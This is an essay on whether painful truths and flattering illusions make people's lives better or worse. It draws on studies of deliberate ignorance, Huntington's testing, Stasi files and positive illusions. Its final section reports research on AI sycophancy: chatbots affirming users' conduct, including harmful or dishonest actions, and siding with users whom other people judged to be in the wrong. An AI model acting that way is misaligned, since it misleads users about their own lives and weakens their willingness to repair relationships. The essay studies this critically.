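Her reasons matter too. If Peter's wife kept quiet because she was afraid of breaking his heart, and found it painful every year on their daughter's birthday, their marriage was probably less damaged than if she had laughed about it with her sister, even though Peter would have been equally ignorant either way. But because he never found out, only someone who accepts the events claim can say that the damage to the marriage made his life worse. On the conditional claim, his wife wronged him by keeping quiet but did not harm him.

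## Can a truth be too painful to be good for you?

Peter's wife may have been right that the truth about their daughter would break his heart. Asta, the mother in Sumner's example, does learn a painful truth. She wants to know how her son died in a war and hopes he didn't suffer, but a soldier tells her that he suffered greatly and describes how he died, and the news devastates her.

Hawkins imagines a continuation of the story in which the images never leave Asta and she doesn't recover. Some people might want such news even if they knew what it would do to them, but Hawkins concludes that knowledge that causes this kind of suffering can't be good for a person. This conclusion covers only extreme cases. News that makes someone less happy, or miserable for a time, doesn't count against the value of knowing. But Hawkins thinks every theory needs an exception for cases like Asta's. Otherwise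 both desire theorists and list theorists would have to call the knowledge good for her.

Hardly anyone will say that hearing the soldier out was good for Asta all things considered, but it may have been good for her in some respect. On a simpler view, knowing how her son died was good for her in one respect, and her suffering outweighed that good. Hawkins treats ordinary bad news this way, and says something similar about flattering beliefs, which can be useful even if they are bad in themselves. For Asta, Hawkins seems to hold the stronger view that severe suffering cancels the value of knowing.

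To choose between these views, we need a case in which the suffering is the same with or without the truth. Suppose the soldier has confused two deaths, and what he tells Asta about her son is really how another man died, which was equally terrible. She is just as haunted, but by things that never happened to her son. On the simpler view, she is worse off than if she had heard the truth, because she has the same pain and is also wrong about his death. On the other view, suffering cancels the value of knowing, so she is no worse off. Many people will feel that the mix-up leaves her at least slightly worse off, which favours the simpler view. But some of them may be thinking of what she owes to her son's memory rather than her well-being.

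The cancelling view also has trouble with gradual changes. If Asta's suffering grows slowly from bearable to severe, there must be a point at which a tiny increase removes the whole value of knowing. A defender of the view could say that the value fades as the suffering grows, but then the view is hard to distinguish from the claim that suffering is worse for people than we had assumed.

The soldier's account may seem to do Asta no good for a less drastic reason, which is that further detail adds nothing once a person's picture of her life is accurate enough to meet Hawkins's threshold. Asta needs to know that her son died in the war, and probably that he suffered, but not what his wounds looked like. So the details that haunt her may never have had any value for her, while the bare fact had some value and might have caused much less of the damage. If so, the soldier would have done better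 to say that her son had suffered and then ask whether she wanted to hear more.

### Adding up a disclosure

If pain can outweigh the value of knowing but doesn't cancel it, someone who is told a painful truth may benefit in two ways, from knowing it and from what she can then do with the knowledge. The suffering it causes is a harm. On the conditional claim, she is also harmed by the fact itself once she knows it. Telling her benefits her overall if the benefits are greater than the harms.

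In the example of the unfaithful husband, the illustrative values were +4 for his wife's knowing and −10 for the affair. Suppose she can do nothing with the news and her suffering from it comes to 2. If the affair was already harming her, learning of it leaves her 2 better off (4 − 2). If it harms her only once she knows, she also loses 10 and ends up 8 worse off. If her suffering comes to 6 instead, she is 2 worse off in the first case and 12 worse off in the second. The last row of the table applies the cancelling view, assuming that a suffering of 6 is severe enough to cancel the value of knowing.

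| Her suffering | Net effect if the affair was already harming her | Net effect if it harms her only once she knows |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +2 | −8 |
| 6 | −2 | −12 |
| 6, cancelling the value of knowing | −6 | −16 |

When the result is negative, its size is also the amount of practical benefit she would need to get from the news to break even. A wife who is about to give up her job and follow her husband abroad might well get more than 8, so telling her could benefit her even on the conditional claim. On her deathbed, she could get almost no practical benefit from the news.

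We have to count the net suffering that knowing causes, because not knowing can hurt too. A woman who has lain awake for months wondering about her husband may suffer less once she knows, even if her suspicions were right. We also have to count her suffering over the rest of her life, not only in the first terrible week. And if the affair is bad for her only because finding out would hurt, as a hedonist would say, we shouldn't subtract both the 10 and the suffering.

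Facts about the future need different treatment. A woman who will develop an inherited disease will find out eventually, whether or not she takes a test now. Refusing the test delays the knowledge but doesn't prevent the disease, so even the conditional claim gives her little reason to refuse. Her choice depends on whether the extra years of dread would harm her more than planning for the illness could help her. The conditional claim matters most for facts that may never come to light, such as an affair.

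### What people choose not to know

Psychologists call it deliberate ignorance when someone turns down information on a question that matters to her, even though it would cost her little or nothing. In *Cassandra's Regret*, Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero (2017) measured how common this is in representative samples of 1,016 adults in Germany and 1,002 in Spain. Interviewers visited people at home and asked whether they would want to know ten things, five of them grim and five mostly pleasant.

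In Germany, 89.5 percent of respondents didn't want to know when their partner would die, and 87.7 percent didn't want to know when they themselves would. When asked to imagine they had just married, 86.5 percent didn't want to know whether the marriage would end in divorce. People were more curious about the pleasant questions, but 76.9 percent still didn't want a friend to tell them the result of a recorded football match they were watching, and 40.3 percent didn't want to know the sex of their unborn child. The Spanish results were similar. Only about one person in a hundred wanted to know the answer to every question.

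Most of these questions are about the future, and nobody could really have told the participants when they would die. One question is closer to the businessman's situation. Participants imagined that they had bought a blue sapphire for 2,000 euros on holiday in Sri Lanka and couldn't return it. In Germany, 51.4 percent said they would pay 50 euros to find out whether the stone was genuine or the dealer had cheated them. Their answers don't reflect only a preference for truth, since a genuine stone is worth insuring, and some of those who refused may just not have wanted to spend the 50 euros.

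The interviewers also asked about paternity and got similar results. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero's *Uncertainty about paternity* discusses that question separately and points out that a DNA test now makes it easy for a man to find out whether he is his child's biological father.

Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero explain these choices by anticipated regret. On their theory, people compare the best and worst things they might learn and avoid whichever option could lead to the greatest regret. In one of their examples, a 50-year-old considers whether to find out when she will die. Compared with not knowing, learning that she will die young would be worth −50 to her, at about the usual age 0, and late in life +20. The possible loss from knowing is larger than the possible gain, so she chooses not to know. The theory predicts that people who avoid risky gambles should also be more likely to choose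 ignorance. They were, but on average by only about 3 or 4 percentage points, so the evidence for this explanation is rather modest.

Decisions about genetic testing for Huntington's disease offer real-world evidence. Huntington's is an inherited, ultimately fatal brain disease that affects movement, thinking and behaviour. Each child of an affected parent has a 50 percent chance of inheriting it, and since 1993 a direct genetic test has been able to show with near certainty who will develop it. In *22 years of predictive testing for Huntington's disease*, Baig, Strong and colleagues (2016) collected the records of all 23 British centres that offer the test. They counted 9,407 predictive tests up to 2014 and estimated that 17.4 percent of adults at 50 percent risk had taken one. Studies that used the same method found 15.4 percent in the Australian state of Victoria and between 12.3 and 14.6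 percent in Northern Ireland.

Not everyone else chose ignorance. Baig and colleagues point out that many people at risk don't know that a relative has the disease, and that others have trouble travelling to a clinic or taking time off work. But according to *Non‐Directiveness and Authenticity in the Predictive Genetic Clinic* (2026), some people decline testing because they fear a bad result, worry about the effect on their children, or have simply decided not to know.

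Among test-takers whose reasons the clinics recorded, 70.5 percent wanted to reduce uncertainty and 57.7 percent wanted to plan for the future. These reasons match the two benefits that can make a painful truth worth hearing, which are less suffering from doubt and a greater ability to act. But the relief may be incomplete. *Exploring mutation carriers’ preferences regarding onset and progression of disease predictions* (2025) notes that people who learn they carry the mutation still don't know when the disease will start, how severe it will be or how fast it will progress.

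*Huntington's disease* (2024), a clinical primer for physicians, attributes the low uptake mainly to the lack of any treatment that changes the course of the disease. If this is right, people decline testing largely because they could do little with the result. Answers to a different survey question fit this explanation. In *Readiness to Accept Genetic Testing for Personalized Medicine* (2022), 78.3 percent of respondents said they would accept a free genetic test if it could improve their treatment. Among those who declined, the most common reason, given by 72.9 percent, was not wanting to learn that they might develop a particular disease later in life.

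A better test of the explanation may come soon. HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD* reports that in November 2026 the American drug regulator agreed to review AMT-130, which could become the first approved treatment designed to slow Huntington's. The regulator hasn't yet concluded that it works. If the treatment is approved and many more people then ask for the test, that would suggest that they had been avoiding it more because they couldn't use the result than because the result might be painful.

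### The unread files

The choice that most resembles the businessman's case is whether to read a secret police file on one's own past. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 200,000 unofficial informants, who reported on colleagues, friends and relatives. Since the early 1990s, people have been able to apply to read their files. *Why people choose deliberate ignorance in times of societal transformation* (Hertwig and Ellerbrock, 2022) reports a representative survey of 2,317 former East Germans. Of the 973 who thought that a file on them might exist, only 28 percent had applied to see it.

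To find out why, Hertwig and Ellerbrock surveyed 134 people who had chosen not to apply and interviewed 22 others at length. The most common reason in the survey, given by 78.4 percent, was that the information was no longer relevant to their lives. But of the 105 people who gave this reason, 104 also gave others, and most mentioned that a relative, friend or colleague might turn out to have been an informant. One man said "relevance" or "relevant" 21 times in his interview, but he also said that such knowledge could haunt a person for a lifetime and destroy friendships.

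Other interviewees were more direct. One woman feared learning that her younger daughter's father had informed on her, partly because it would show how badly she had misjudged him. She preferred to give him the benefit of the doubt. A man who complained about the bureaucracy had filled in the forms more than once without sending them. He then admitted that he didn't want to find out who had betrayed him. He suspected a former partner.

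Many of the interviewees seem never to have considered that the file might clear the person they suspected. A woman who half believes that her sister informed on her already suffers somewhat without knowing the truth, and the file might end that suffering. On the conditional claim, too, finding out might be good for her, because she might learn that her sister had been loyal all along.

For some people, reading the file was worth the pain. Roland Jahn, a dissident who later ran the agency in charge of the files, learned from his file that a tutor's report had led to his expulsion from university. He also learned that his lawyer, whom he had considered a friend, had been an informant while Jahn was in prison. Jahn said knowing this helped him retrieve the life that had been stolen from him. None of the 22 interviewees who left their files unread reported imprisonment or comparably severe abuse.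 Hertwig and Ellerbrock suggest that such an experience may separate people who feel compelled to read their files from those who don't. The interviewees had volunteered in response to press and radio appeals, so they may not be typical of people who never applied.

### Preferred, or better?

These choices show that people prefer ignorance, but that isn't enough to conclude that ignorance is often better for them. What they prefer may not be best for them, for several reasons.

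One comes from the regret theory itself. Suppose the 50-year-old has a 10 percent chance of dying young, a 50 percent chance of dying at about the usual age and a 40 percent chance of living long. On the figures above, finding out is worth 3 to her on average, since a 10 percent chance of −50 comes to −5 and a 40 percent chance of +20 comes to +8. She still chooses not to know, because she considers only the worst possible regret and ignores how likely it is. If people choose this way, some of them turn down information they could expect to benefit from. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero write that someone who knew when her partner would die could decide how much to save and how much time to spend with him, and could spare him a last round of useless chemotherapy.

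People also have to guess how the news would affect them, and those who choose not to know never find out whether they guessed correctly. Someone who regrets reading her file can warn her friends, but someone who leaves hers unread can't tell them that she would have been glad to read it. In the Stasi survey, 22.4 percent said they had not read their files partly because they knew people who regretted reading their own.

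Some people chose not to read their files for reasons other than their own good. One pastor left his unread partly out of concern for the informant, who had probably been coerced and might be hurt by a confrontation. Others saw their refusal as opposition to the reunified state, which they thought had no right to control the files. They may have been right to refuse, but we can infer very little from their refusal about whether reading the files would have been good for them.

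The best evidence would compare how people fare after choosing to know with how similar people fare after choosing not to. This comparison is hard to make for Huntington's disease. *Maintaining psychological well‐being when living at risk of Huntington's disease* (2024) points out that researchers know less about people who decline the test, because these people may have little contact with health services. People who take the test may also expect to cope better than those who decline it, so even good data on both groups wouldn't show how those who declined would have reacted to a result.

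Even if ignorance really is better for most people who choose it, knowing could still be good for them in one respect. The sapphire question comes closest to measuring whether people value the truth for itself, because little pain is at stake, and respondents were about evenly divided on it.

A desire theorist will see less of a gap between what people prefer and what is better for them. But the people in these studies mostly wanted to avoid pain or trouble, so if they misjudged how much to expect, even a desire theorist can say they chose badly.

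### A right not to know

The Council of Europe's 1997 convention on human rights and biomedicine entitles people to any information collected about their health, but also requires others to respect a wish not to be told. Genetic clinics take a similar approach. *Psychosocial Impact of Huntington's Disease and Incentives to Improve Care* (2022), a survey of affected families in Slovakia, stresses that people should be free to stop testing at any step and return to it later in life. The respondents at risk were determined not to take the test, partly because they feared information they could never undo. Clinics have good reason to wait for a request, because people can usually change their minds after refusing a test but can't unlearn its result.

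Both sides of the philosophical debate appeal to autonomy. Roberto Andorno, who defends the right not to know, argues that choosing not to know is an exercise of autonomy, so a doctor who forces a result on someone takes a decision about her life away from her. Rosamond Rhodes replies that if autonomy is the reason people are entitled to information, it can't also be a reason for them to refuse it. John Harris and Kirsty Keywood argue similarly that someone who lacks information relevant to her important choices can't govern her own life.

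Andorno and his opponents disagree mainly about what autonomy is. He means a person's authority to decide, while they mean how well equipped she is to decide. A woman who refuses a Huntington's test uses her authority, but she then has to choose a career, and whether to have children, without information that is very relevant to both.

In her case, the objection is weaker than it looks, because she knows that her risk is 50 percent and can plan for both possibilities, even if no single plan suits both very well. Accepting the test isn't always the more autonomous choice either, since some people seek it because family or friends keep asking. The deceived businessman, by contrast, hadn't refused any information, because he didn't know there was any to refuse, so a right not to know doesn't excuse his family.

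A person's decision about testing also affects relatives. If a man whose grandfather had Huntington's tests positive, his parent on that side almost certainly carries the mutation too, and that parent may have chosen never to find out. A father who refuses the test may leave his grown children without information they need for their own plans. These effects may limit the right, and may even give the father a duty to find out. But he would owe that duty to his children, and fulfilling it could still make his own life worse.

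For the same reason, respecting a refusal doesn't settle what benefits the person who refuses. People can have a right to make a choice that is bad for them. Hawkins similarly distinguished what was best for Rupina from respect for her directive. The distinction also applies when someone asks for the truth, as Asta did. She had a strong claim to the truth about her son, and the soldier may have been right to answer her, even if the answer ruined her life.

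Appealing to rights helps even less when a person hasn't said whether she wants to know. A genetic counsellor can ask a client whether she wants her result, because the client already knows she is at risk. But a friend who knows about an affair can't ask the wife whether she would want to be told without giving the secret away. The friend has to judge how much the news would hurt her and for how long, and what she could still do about her marriage.

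## Do flattering beliefs about oneself make life go better?

People who leave a police file unread know that they are missing something. Much more often, people are wrong about themselves without knowing it or choosing to be, in mild and pleasant ways. A man may think he is a bit funnier than he is, or a better driver. If such mistakes make people happier, seeing one's own life accurately means giving up some happiness, even when the truth contains nothing terrible.

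For much of the twentieth century, psychologists assumed that seeing reality accurately was part of mental health. Marie Jahoda, who reviewed theories of mental health in the 1950s, described the healthy person as able to take in unwelcome facts without distorting them to fit her wishes. Taylor and Brown quote her in *Illusion and Well-Being* (1988), but argued that the evidence no longer supported this view. They argued that most people overrate their own qualities, exaggerate their control over events and are too optimistic about their future. They called these mild, lasting errors positive illusions, and suggested that such illusions help people to be content, care about others and do productive work, especially after a setback.

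In one study they cite, observers watched college students do a group task and rated how friendly, warm and assertive each student was. The students rated themselves more favourably than the observers rated them. Other experiments found that people think they have more control over dice they throw themselves than over dice someone else throws for them.

The findings on depression were more troubling for anyone who values accuracy. Moderately depressed people described themselves much as observers saw them, and they overestimated their control less than other people did. Taylor and Brown acknowledged some exceptions to this pattern. Even where it holds, it needn't mean that accuracy makes people depressed, since depression may lower self-ratings that were too high to begin with. The pattern has also become doubtful. In 2022 the psychologists Amelia Dev, Don Moore and colleagues gave 380 people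 a classic test of perceived control and found no sign that depressive symptoms were related to illusions of control.

### When is a high opinion of oneself a mistake?

Much of the evidence for illusions about personal qualities is that most people rate themselves above average. Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues (2019) examined this tendency in a meta-analysis, *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation*. Most people can be better than average, although Taylor and Brown thought they couldn't and concluded that these ratings had to involve illusion. If nine drivers have never had an accident and a tenth has had ten, the average is one accident each, and nine of the ten drivers are better than average. Most people can't be in the top half, but when most place themselves there, we still can't tell from the figures which of them are wrong. If 80 drivers in 100 place themselves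 in the top half, at least 30 are mistaken, but the other 50 may be right.

Someone can also rate herself above average because she underrates other people. *The Illusion of Moral Superiority* compared 270 participants' ratings of others with the participants' average self-rating. The gap was wider for morality than for sociability or traits such as competence. If the self-ratings were roughly accurate, participants underrated other people's morality rather than overrating their own.

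Researchers get closer to measuring an illusion when they compare a self-rating with an outside benchmark, such as an intelligence test or the opinions of people who know the person. But objective tests cover only a few narrow abilities and can't measure, for example, how good a father someone is. Friends can also be wrong. Many studies therefore use questionnaires that measure narcissism or a tendency to claim implausible virtues, and treat a high score as a sign of an inflated self-view.

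The benefits are also hard to measure, because a woman who overrates herself as a driver and colleague may also overrate her happiness. Answers like hers would then link illusion with happiness even if people like her were no happier than anyone else.

Colvin and Block (1994), in *Do Positive Illusions Foster Mental-Health*, examined Taylor and Brown's reasoning and the studies behind it, and concluded that illusions had not been shown to promote mental health. Taylor and Brown (1994), in *Positive Illusions and Well Being Revisited*, replied that their critics had concentrated on three pages of their article that documented only how common illusions are, and that the evidence of benefits came in the next section. Block and Colvin (1994), in *Positive Illusions and Well-Being Revisited*, answered that the two interpretations could not be reconciled and urged motivated readers to evaluate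 both for themselves.

### Who says that self-enhancers are happy?

Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment*, combined results from 299 samples with 126,916 people. They define self-enhancement as the tendency to maintain an unrealistically positive view of oneself. They measured personal adjustment by life satisfaction, pleasant and unpleasant feelings, and depression, and separately examined how favourably other people judged self-enhancers. Their main correlations were as follows, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

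| What self-enhancement was compared with | Correlation | Studies | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustment, by the person's own report | 0.18 | 237 | 117,141 |
| The same, using only outside benchmarks to measure self-enhancement | 0.20 | 25 | 5,589 |
| Adjustment, as reported by others | 0.12 | 29 | 4,760 |
| Adjustment, as reported by mental health experts | 0.25 | 6 | 681 |
| How favourably strangers judged the person | 0.11 | 22 | 3,633 |
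| How favourably acquaintances judged the person | −0.04 | 30 | 7,201 |

These effects are small. If we split people at the midpoint on both measures, a correlation of 0.18 would put roughly 56 percent of the stronger self-enhancers in the happier half, versus 44 percent of the rest. The good impression self-enhancers make on strangers disappears as people get to know them, since the last figure in the table is not statistically different from zero. People who overrated their competence or drive also came across as somewhat less warm.

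Reports from other people avoid the person's own bias, but they can introduce a different one. In three studies, researchers subtracted friends' ratings of a person from her self-rating and then asked the same friends how well adjusted she was. Suppose Carla and Dina both rate their own leadership at 7. Carla's friends like her, so they rate her leadership at 7 and say she is happy. Dina's friends have come to dislike her, so they rate her leadership at 4 and say she seems unhappy. Dina counts as a self-enhancer by 3 points, and self-enhancement appears to go with unhappiness, although her friends' dislike produced both results. The average correlation between self-enhancement and adjustment in the three studies was −0.17. Dufner and colleagues reasonably left these studies out of the figures in the table, and think this method explains some of the most negative findings in the older literature.

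They also combined ten studies that followed a total of 1,432 people over time. Stronger self-enhancers later did somewhat better than their earlier adjustment would have predicted, which suggests that self-enhancement can precede better adjustment. But other studies have found that happy people later become more self-enhancing, so the influence may well run both ways.

The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack is much less impressed by the studies that used other people's reports, which he reviewed on his blog, Replication Index. Many measured illusion with questionnaires about socially desirable traits, but someone who claims to be considerate may really be considerate. Others relied on first impressions. In one study of 124 people, self-enhancement had a correlation of 0.36 with near-strangers' first ratings of adjustment, but −0.11 with their later ratings. Taylor et al. (2003) concluded from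 several measures and several judges that self-enhancers are mentally healthier and make a better impression. Schimmack points out that only 55 of the 92 participants were rated by a friend, and that the friends' ratings of mental health were not significantly related to self-enhancement.

Schimmack and Hyunji Kim then studied 458 families, each with a student and both parents. They measured illusion by how favourably people rated themselves across unrelated personality traits, and well-being by what the three family members' ratings of it had in common. They found no significant relation between the two. The relation was much stronger when they used people's ratings of their own well-being instead.

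Schimmack concludes that there is no scientific evidence yet for Taylor and Brown's view. This seems too strong, since he acknowledges that his own result doesn't prove illusions have no benefits. Happiness is also partly private, and a woman may be quietly pleased with herself without her parents noticing. Measuring happiness by what a family agrees on therefore excludes some of her real happiness along with her bias. Self-enhancers do say they are happier, but it remains unclear how much of that happiness other people can see.

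### Thinking well of oneself or too well

Most of these studies also fail to separate a high opinion of oneself from an inflated one. Humberg, Dufner and colleagues (2018), in *Why Condition-Based Regression Analysis (CRA) is Indeed a Valid Test of Self-Enhancement*, explain how to do it. Let H be a person's happiness, S her rating of her own ability and T her score on a test of that ability. Researchers estimate the equation

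H = β₀ + β₁S + β₂T

and conclude that inflation itself goes with happiness only if β₁ is positive and β₂ is negative. The first condition means that, of two equally able people, the one with the higher opinion of herself is happier. The second means that, of two people with the same opinion of themselves, the *less* able one is happier.

The second condition is easy to overlook. The table below uses invented numbers. Happiness in the first column is calculated as 4 + 0.4S, so only the person's opinion of herself matters. In the second it is 4 + 0.4S − 0.2T, so overrating herself also helps.

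| | Self-rating | Test score | Happiness if only the self-rating matters | Happiness if inflation matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able and knows it | 8 | 8 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Less able and overrates herself | 8 | 4 | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| Less able and knows it | 4 | 4 | 5.6 | 4.8 |

In the first happiness column, the woman who overrates herself is only as happy as the able woman, who sees herself accurately. But she is happier than the two accurate women are on average (7.2 against 6.4), so a simple comparison would wrongly suggest that her illusion makes her happier. Humberg and colleagues warn that the usual ways of scoring the gap between a self-rating and a benchmark tend to lead to this mistake. The correlation of 0.20 in the meta-analysis comes from scores of this kind, so it may partly reflect the benefits of thinking highly of oneself, whether or not one is right to.

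In *Is accurate, positive, or inflated self-perception most advantageous for psychological adjustment?*, Humberg, Dufner and colleagues (2019) applied a stricter analysis to five studies with 2,823 people. They compared people's views of their own reasoning ability and vocabulary with objective measures, and used six indicators of how well people felt and got on with others. For most indicators, the best predictor was how positive the self-view was, though inflation had a few specific effects. The evidence generally went against the idea that accurate self-views are best. It also generally went against the idea that slightly exaggerated self-views are best, which is close to what Taylor and Brown had proposed.

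Another study from 2019, by He and Côté, was also inconclusive. The student newspaper The Varsity reported in *Self insight is not as important as your teachers have said* (2019) that their results did not meet the conditions for any of the five hypotheses they tested, though some patterns may favour self-enhancement.

If Humberg and colleagues are right, an able person loses nothing by seeing herself accurately, but someone of modest ability can have a high opinion of her ability only by being wrong. She could perhaps get the same benefit, without any illusion, by caring more about something she is good at. The result might also be different for beliefs that are more central to people's lives than beliefs about their vocabulary, such as the belief that one is a good mother.

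### Seeing a partner as better than he is

Taylor and Brown noted that people also see their friends as better than average, and give friends and relatives more credit for success and less blame for failure than they give other people. *Adaptive value of positive illusions* (2025), a recent review, also counts favourable beliefs about significant others as positive illusions. Some evidence links these beliefs to satisfaction. *Toward an explanation of cultural differences in subjective well-being* (2024) describes research in which European Canadians viewed themselves and their close friends too favourably more often than Asian Canadians did, which partly explained their higher life satisfaction.

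The best-known work on romantic partners is by Sandra Murray, John Holmes and Dale Griffin. In a study published in 1996, they asked dating and married people to describe themselves, their partners and an ideal partner. People tended to see their partners more favourably than the partners saw themselves, and were happier in the relationship when each idealised the other. In a second study, they followed dating couples for a year. The couples who idealised each other most were the most likely to stay together, and reported fewer conflicts and doubts as time went on.

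It is hard to say how much of this is illusion, because people can be wrong about themselves. A wife who thinks her husband is kinder than he thinks he is may be right. Murray and her colleagues also found that people gradually came to share their partners' idealised images of them. If a man becomes more patient because his wife believes he is patient, her initially false belief becomes true. The benefit would then come partly from the change her belief caused, and that is not a reason to remain mistaken.

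Staying together is also not always good for a person. Quoyle, in *The Shipping News*, adores a wife who despises him. He might score very high on a measure of idealisation, and he would have been much better off leaving. The people in these studies mostly exaggerated the virtues of someone who probably did love them, but Kagan's businessman was wrong about whether he was loved at all. We can therefore learn little about him from research on idealisation.

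### What a satisfaction score leaves out

All this evidence is about whether illusions are useful, meaning whether they raise satisfaction, improve mood or help people get on with others. Hawkins's simplest reply is that a useful belief can still be bad for a person in itself. Suppose flattering herself raises a woman's satisfaction by 3. If accuracy has no value in itself, she is 3 better off. If the accuracy she loses was worth 2, she is only 1 better off. A satisfaction questionnaire would give the same result either way, so no such study can show which is right. The man whose family secretly despises him would also report high satisfaction, though people on average judge that he is doing less well than if his family loved him.

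Likewise, if researchers had found that people with accurate beliefs about themselves were the happiest, they would have shown only that accuracy helps make people happy, not that it is itself part of well-being.

Badhwar's related objection in *Is Realism Really Bad for You?* (2008) is that Taylor and Brown treat happiness as a purely subjective state and count it as a sign of mental health, although unhappiness can be an appropriate response to severe misfortune. She counts a life as happy only if it is realistic and worthwhile, so no finding about cheerful self-enhancers could show that they are happy in her sense. A critic can fairly reply that this assumes what is in dispute.

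But Badhwar also holds that realism is an important means to feeling fulfilled, because unwelcome facts do not go away when we ignore them. The evidence so far gives this empirical claim limited support, since neither the meta-analysis nor the stricter tests found that people with accurate views of themselves feel best. The studies are mostly about mild self-flattery, though, whereas her argument is strongest for people who habitually refuse to face serious problems.

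A hedonist judges a flattering belief only by whether it is useful, so evidence about its usefulness matters a great deal to her. The evidence also matters to someone who thinks accuracy is good in one respect, because she still has to decide whether a particular illusion is worth correcting.

### When does an illusion stop being harmless?

Hawkins herself finds the simple reply too simple, because on her threshold view a few small errors do not harm someone whose picture of her life is accurate enough. Drawing on Taylor's work, she adds that common illusions are useful only because they fit with a person's other, correct beliefs and respond to feedback. A moderately funny man may think he is very funny, but he will not usually think he is patient if he has no patience. If people plainly don't find him funny, he will lower his opinion of himself, though perhaps not far enough, since it started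 too high.

This seems a fair description of many illusions, but the evidence that they respond to feedback is mixed. Taylor and Gollwitzer (1995) asked how people with such favourable biases manage in the real world. They found that people who were weighing up a decision saw themselves and their risks less favourably than people who were planning how to carry one out. If this is typical, people tend to see themselves more accurately when accuracy is most useful. On the other hand, UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don’t Dent Positive Self-Assessments* describes research in which people went on rating themselves above average when faced with objective data to the contrary. It adds that the least competent people tend to overestimate themselves the most.

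The size of an illusion matters too, but nobody has found the point at which it becomes harmful. The Stanford Center on Longevity's summary of Taylor and Brown's 1994 reply gives the belief that one can make the sun rise as an example of an illusion too unrealistic to be healthy, but hardly any real case is that clear. Dufner and colleagues could not tell whether the benefits of self-enhancement keep growing, level off or reverse as self-enhancement increases, because there were too few studies on the question.

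Whether someone is better off without an illusion may depend more on what it hides than on how large it is. Badhwar imagines a parent whose habitual negligence contributed to a child's death. She thinks that if he already knows he is negligent and is working on it, learning of his part in the death would only add guilt to his grief. But if nothing else would make him change, he is better off knowing. By the same reasoning, a father who wrongly thinks he is the funniest man in his office probably doesn't need to be corrected, but one who wrongly thinks he never leaves the medicine cupboard open probably does, although his mistake is smaller.

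A belief can also meet one of Hawkins's two conditions without meeting the other. The businessman may have been open to feedback, but his belief that his wife loved him didn't exaggerate anything real, and the feedback he got was false. Even a mild illusion that honest feedback would correct can last a lifetime if everyone around a person is too polite, too fond of him or too dependent on him to give it, as when the moderately funny man keeps overrating his jokes because his employees laugh at them.

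## Are people worse off when AI systems tell them what they want to hear about their lives?

Employees may laugh at their boss's jokes because they depend on him, but a chatbot can flatter people without depending on them. Companies train chatbots partly on what users like, and users tend to like agreement. This encourages sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to agree with, praise or affirm its user beyond what the facts support.

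Early research on sycophancy mostly concerned factual claims, such as whether a chatbot would agree with a user who thought Nice was the capital of France. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) study what they call social sycophancy, in which the system affirms the user's conduct, motives or side of a quarrel. A chatbot can flatter a user in this way even while contradicting her, as when a woman writes that she thinks she did something wrong and it replies that she did what was right for her.

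Kagan's businessman was wrong about his life because other people hid the facts from him. A chatbot's user supplies the facts herself, usually only from her own side, and the danger is that the chatbot won't correct her if she misinterprets them.

### Eleven models and three experiments

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 AI models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. They used 3,027 requests for advice, 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest actions, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the writer in all 2,000 posts, but the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of them. The models also endorsed 47 percent of the harmful or dishonest actions.

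On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. This seems to mean 49 percentage points, because Cheng and colleagues plot the results as differences from the human rate, which was 39 percent for the requests for advice and zero for the Reddit posts. The rate for the Reddit posts is zero partly because they chose only posts where the vote had gone against the writer, and some individual readers may have disagreed with the vote.

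The models included GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. The results appeared in a preprint in October 2025, so all the models tested were more than a year old by the end of 2026.

Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people then tested how flattering replies affect users. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma described on Reddit, where readers had blamed the writer, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their conduct. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their past for eight turns with a chatbot that was either affirming or critical. Everyone then rated, on 7-point scales, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. The table shows the difference in ratings between affirming and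 critical replies.

| | Imagined dilemma, first experiment | Imagined dilemma, second experiment | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Conviction of being in the right | +2.04 (62%) | +1.53 (43%) | +1.04 (25%) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 (28%) | −1.03 (21%) | −0.49 (10%) |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dilemma. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75 percent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read an affirming one. Yet participants rated the affirming replies as better, trusted their source more and were about 13 percent more willing to use it again. Some called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "honest". Participants' conviction that they were right and their willingness to repair the relationship did not differ significantly by whether the reply sounded warm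 or mechanical, or by whether they thought a human had written it.

Knowing about the flattery doesn't seem to help much either. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a flattering chatbot. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong. Those who saw the banner trusted the chatbot a little less, but the warning didn't reliably make them less convinced that they were right or more willing to make amends.

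### What newer models do

Researchers have since tested models from 2026, but none of the studies here covers models released that autumn. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analyses about 38,000 conversations in which users asked its chatbot, Claude, what to do in their lives. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9 percent of them, but in 25 percent of those about relationships. The rate was 18 percent when users pushed back against what Claude had said, compared with 9 percent when they didn't. Claude Opus 4.7 flattered users about relationships roughly half as often as Opus 4.6 in a test built from conversations where earlier versions had done so. Another Claude model did the grading, so independent measurements are useful.

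*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026) compared ten models on 20 real conflicts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flattered least, and GLM-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao Seed 1.8 flattered most. The models generally flattered more in personal conflicts than in conflicts at work. Here too, AI models rated the responses.

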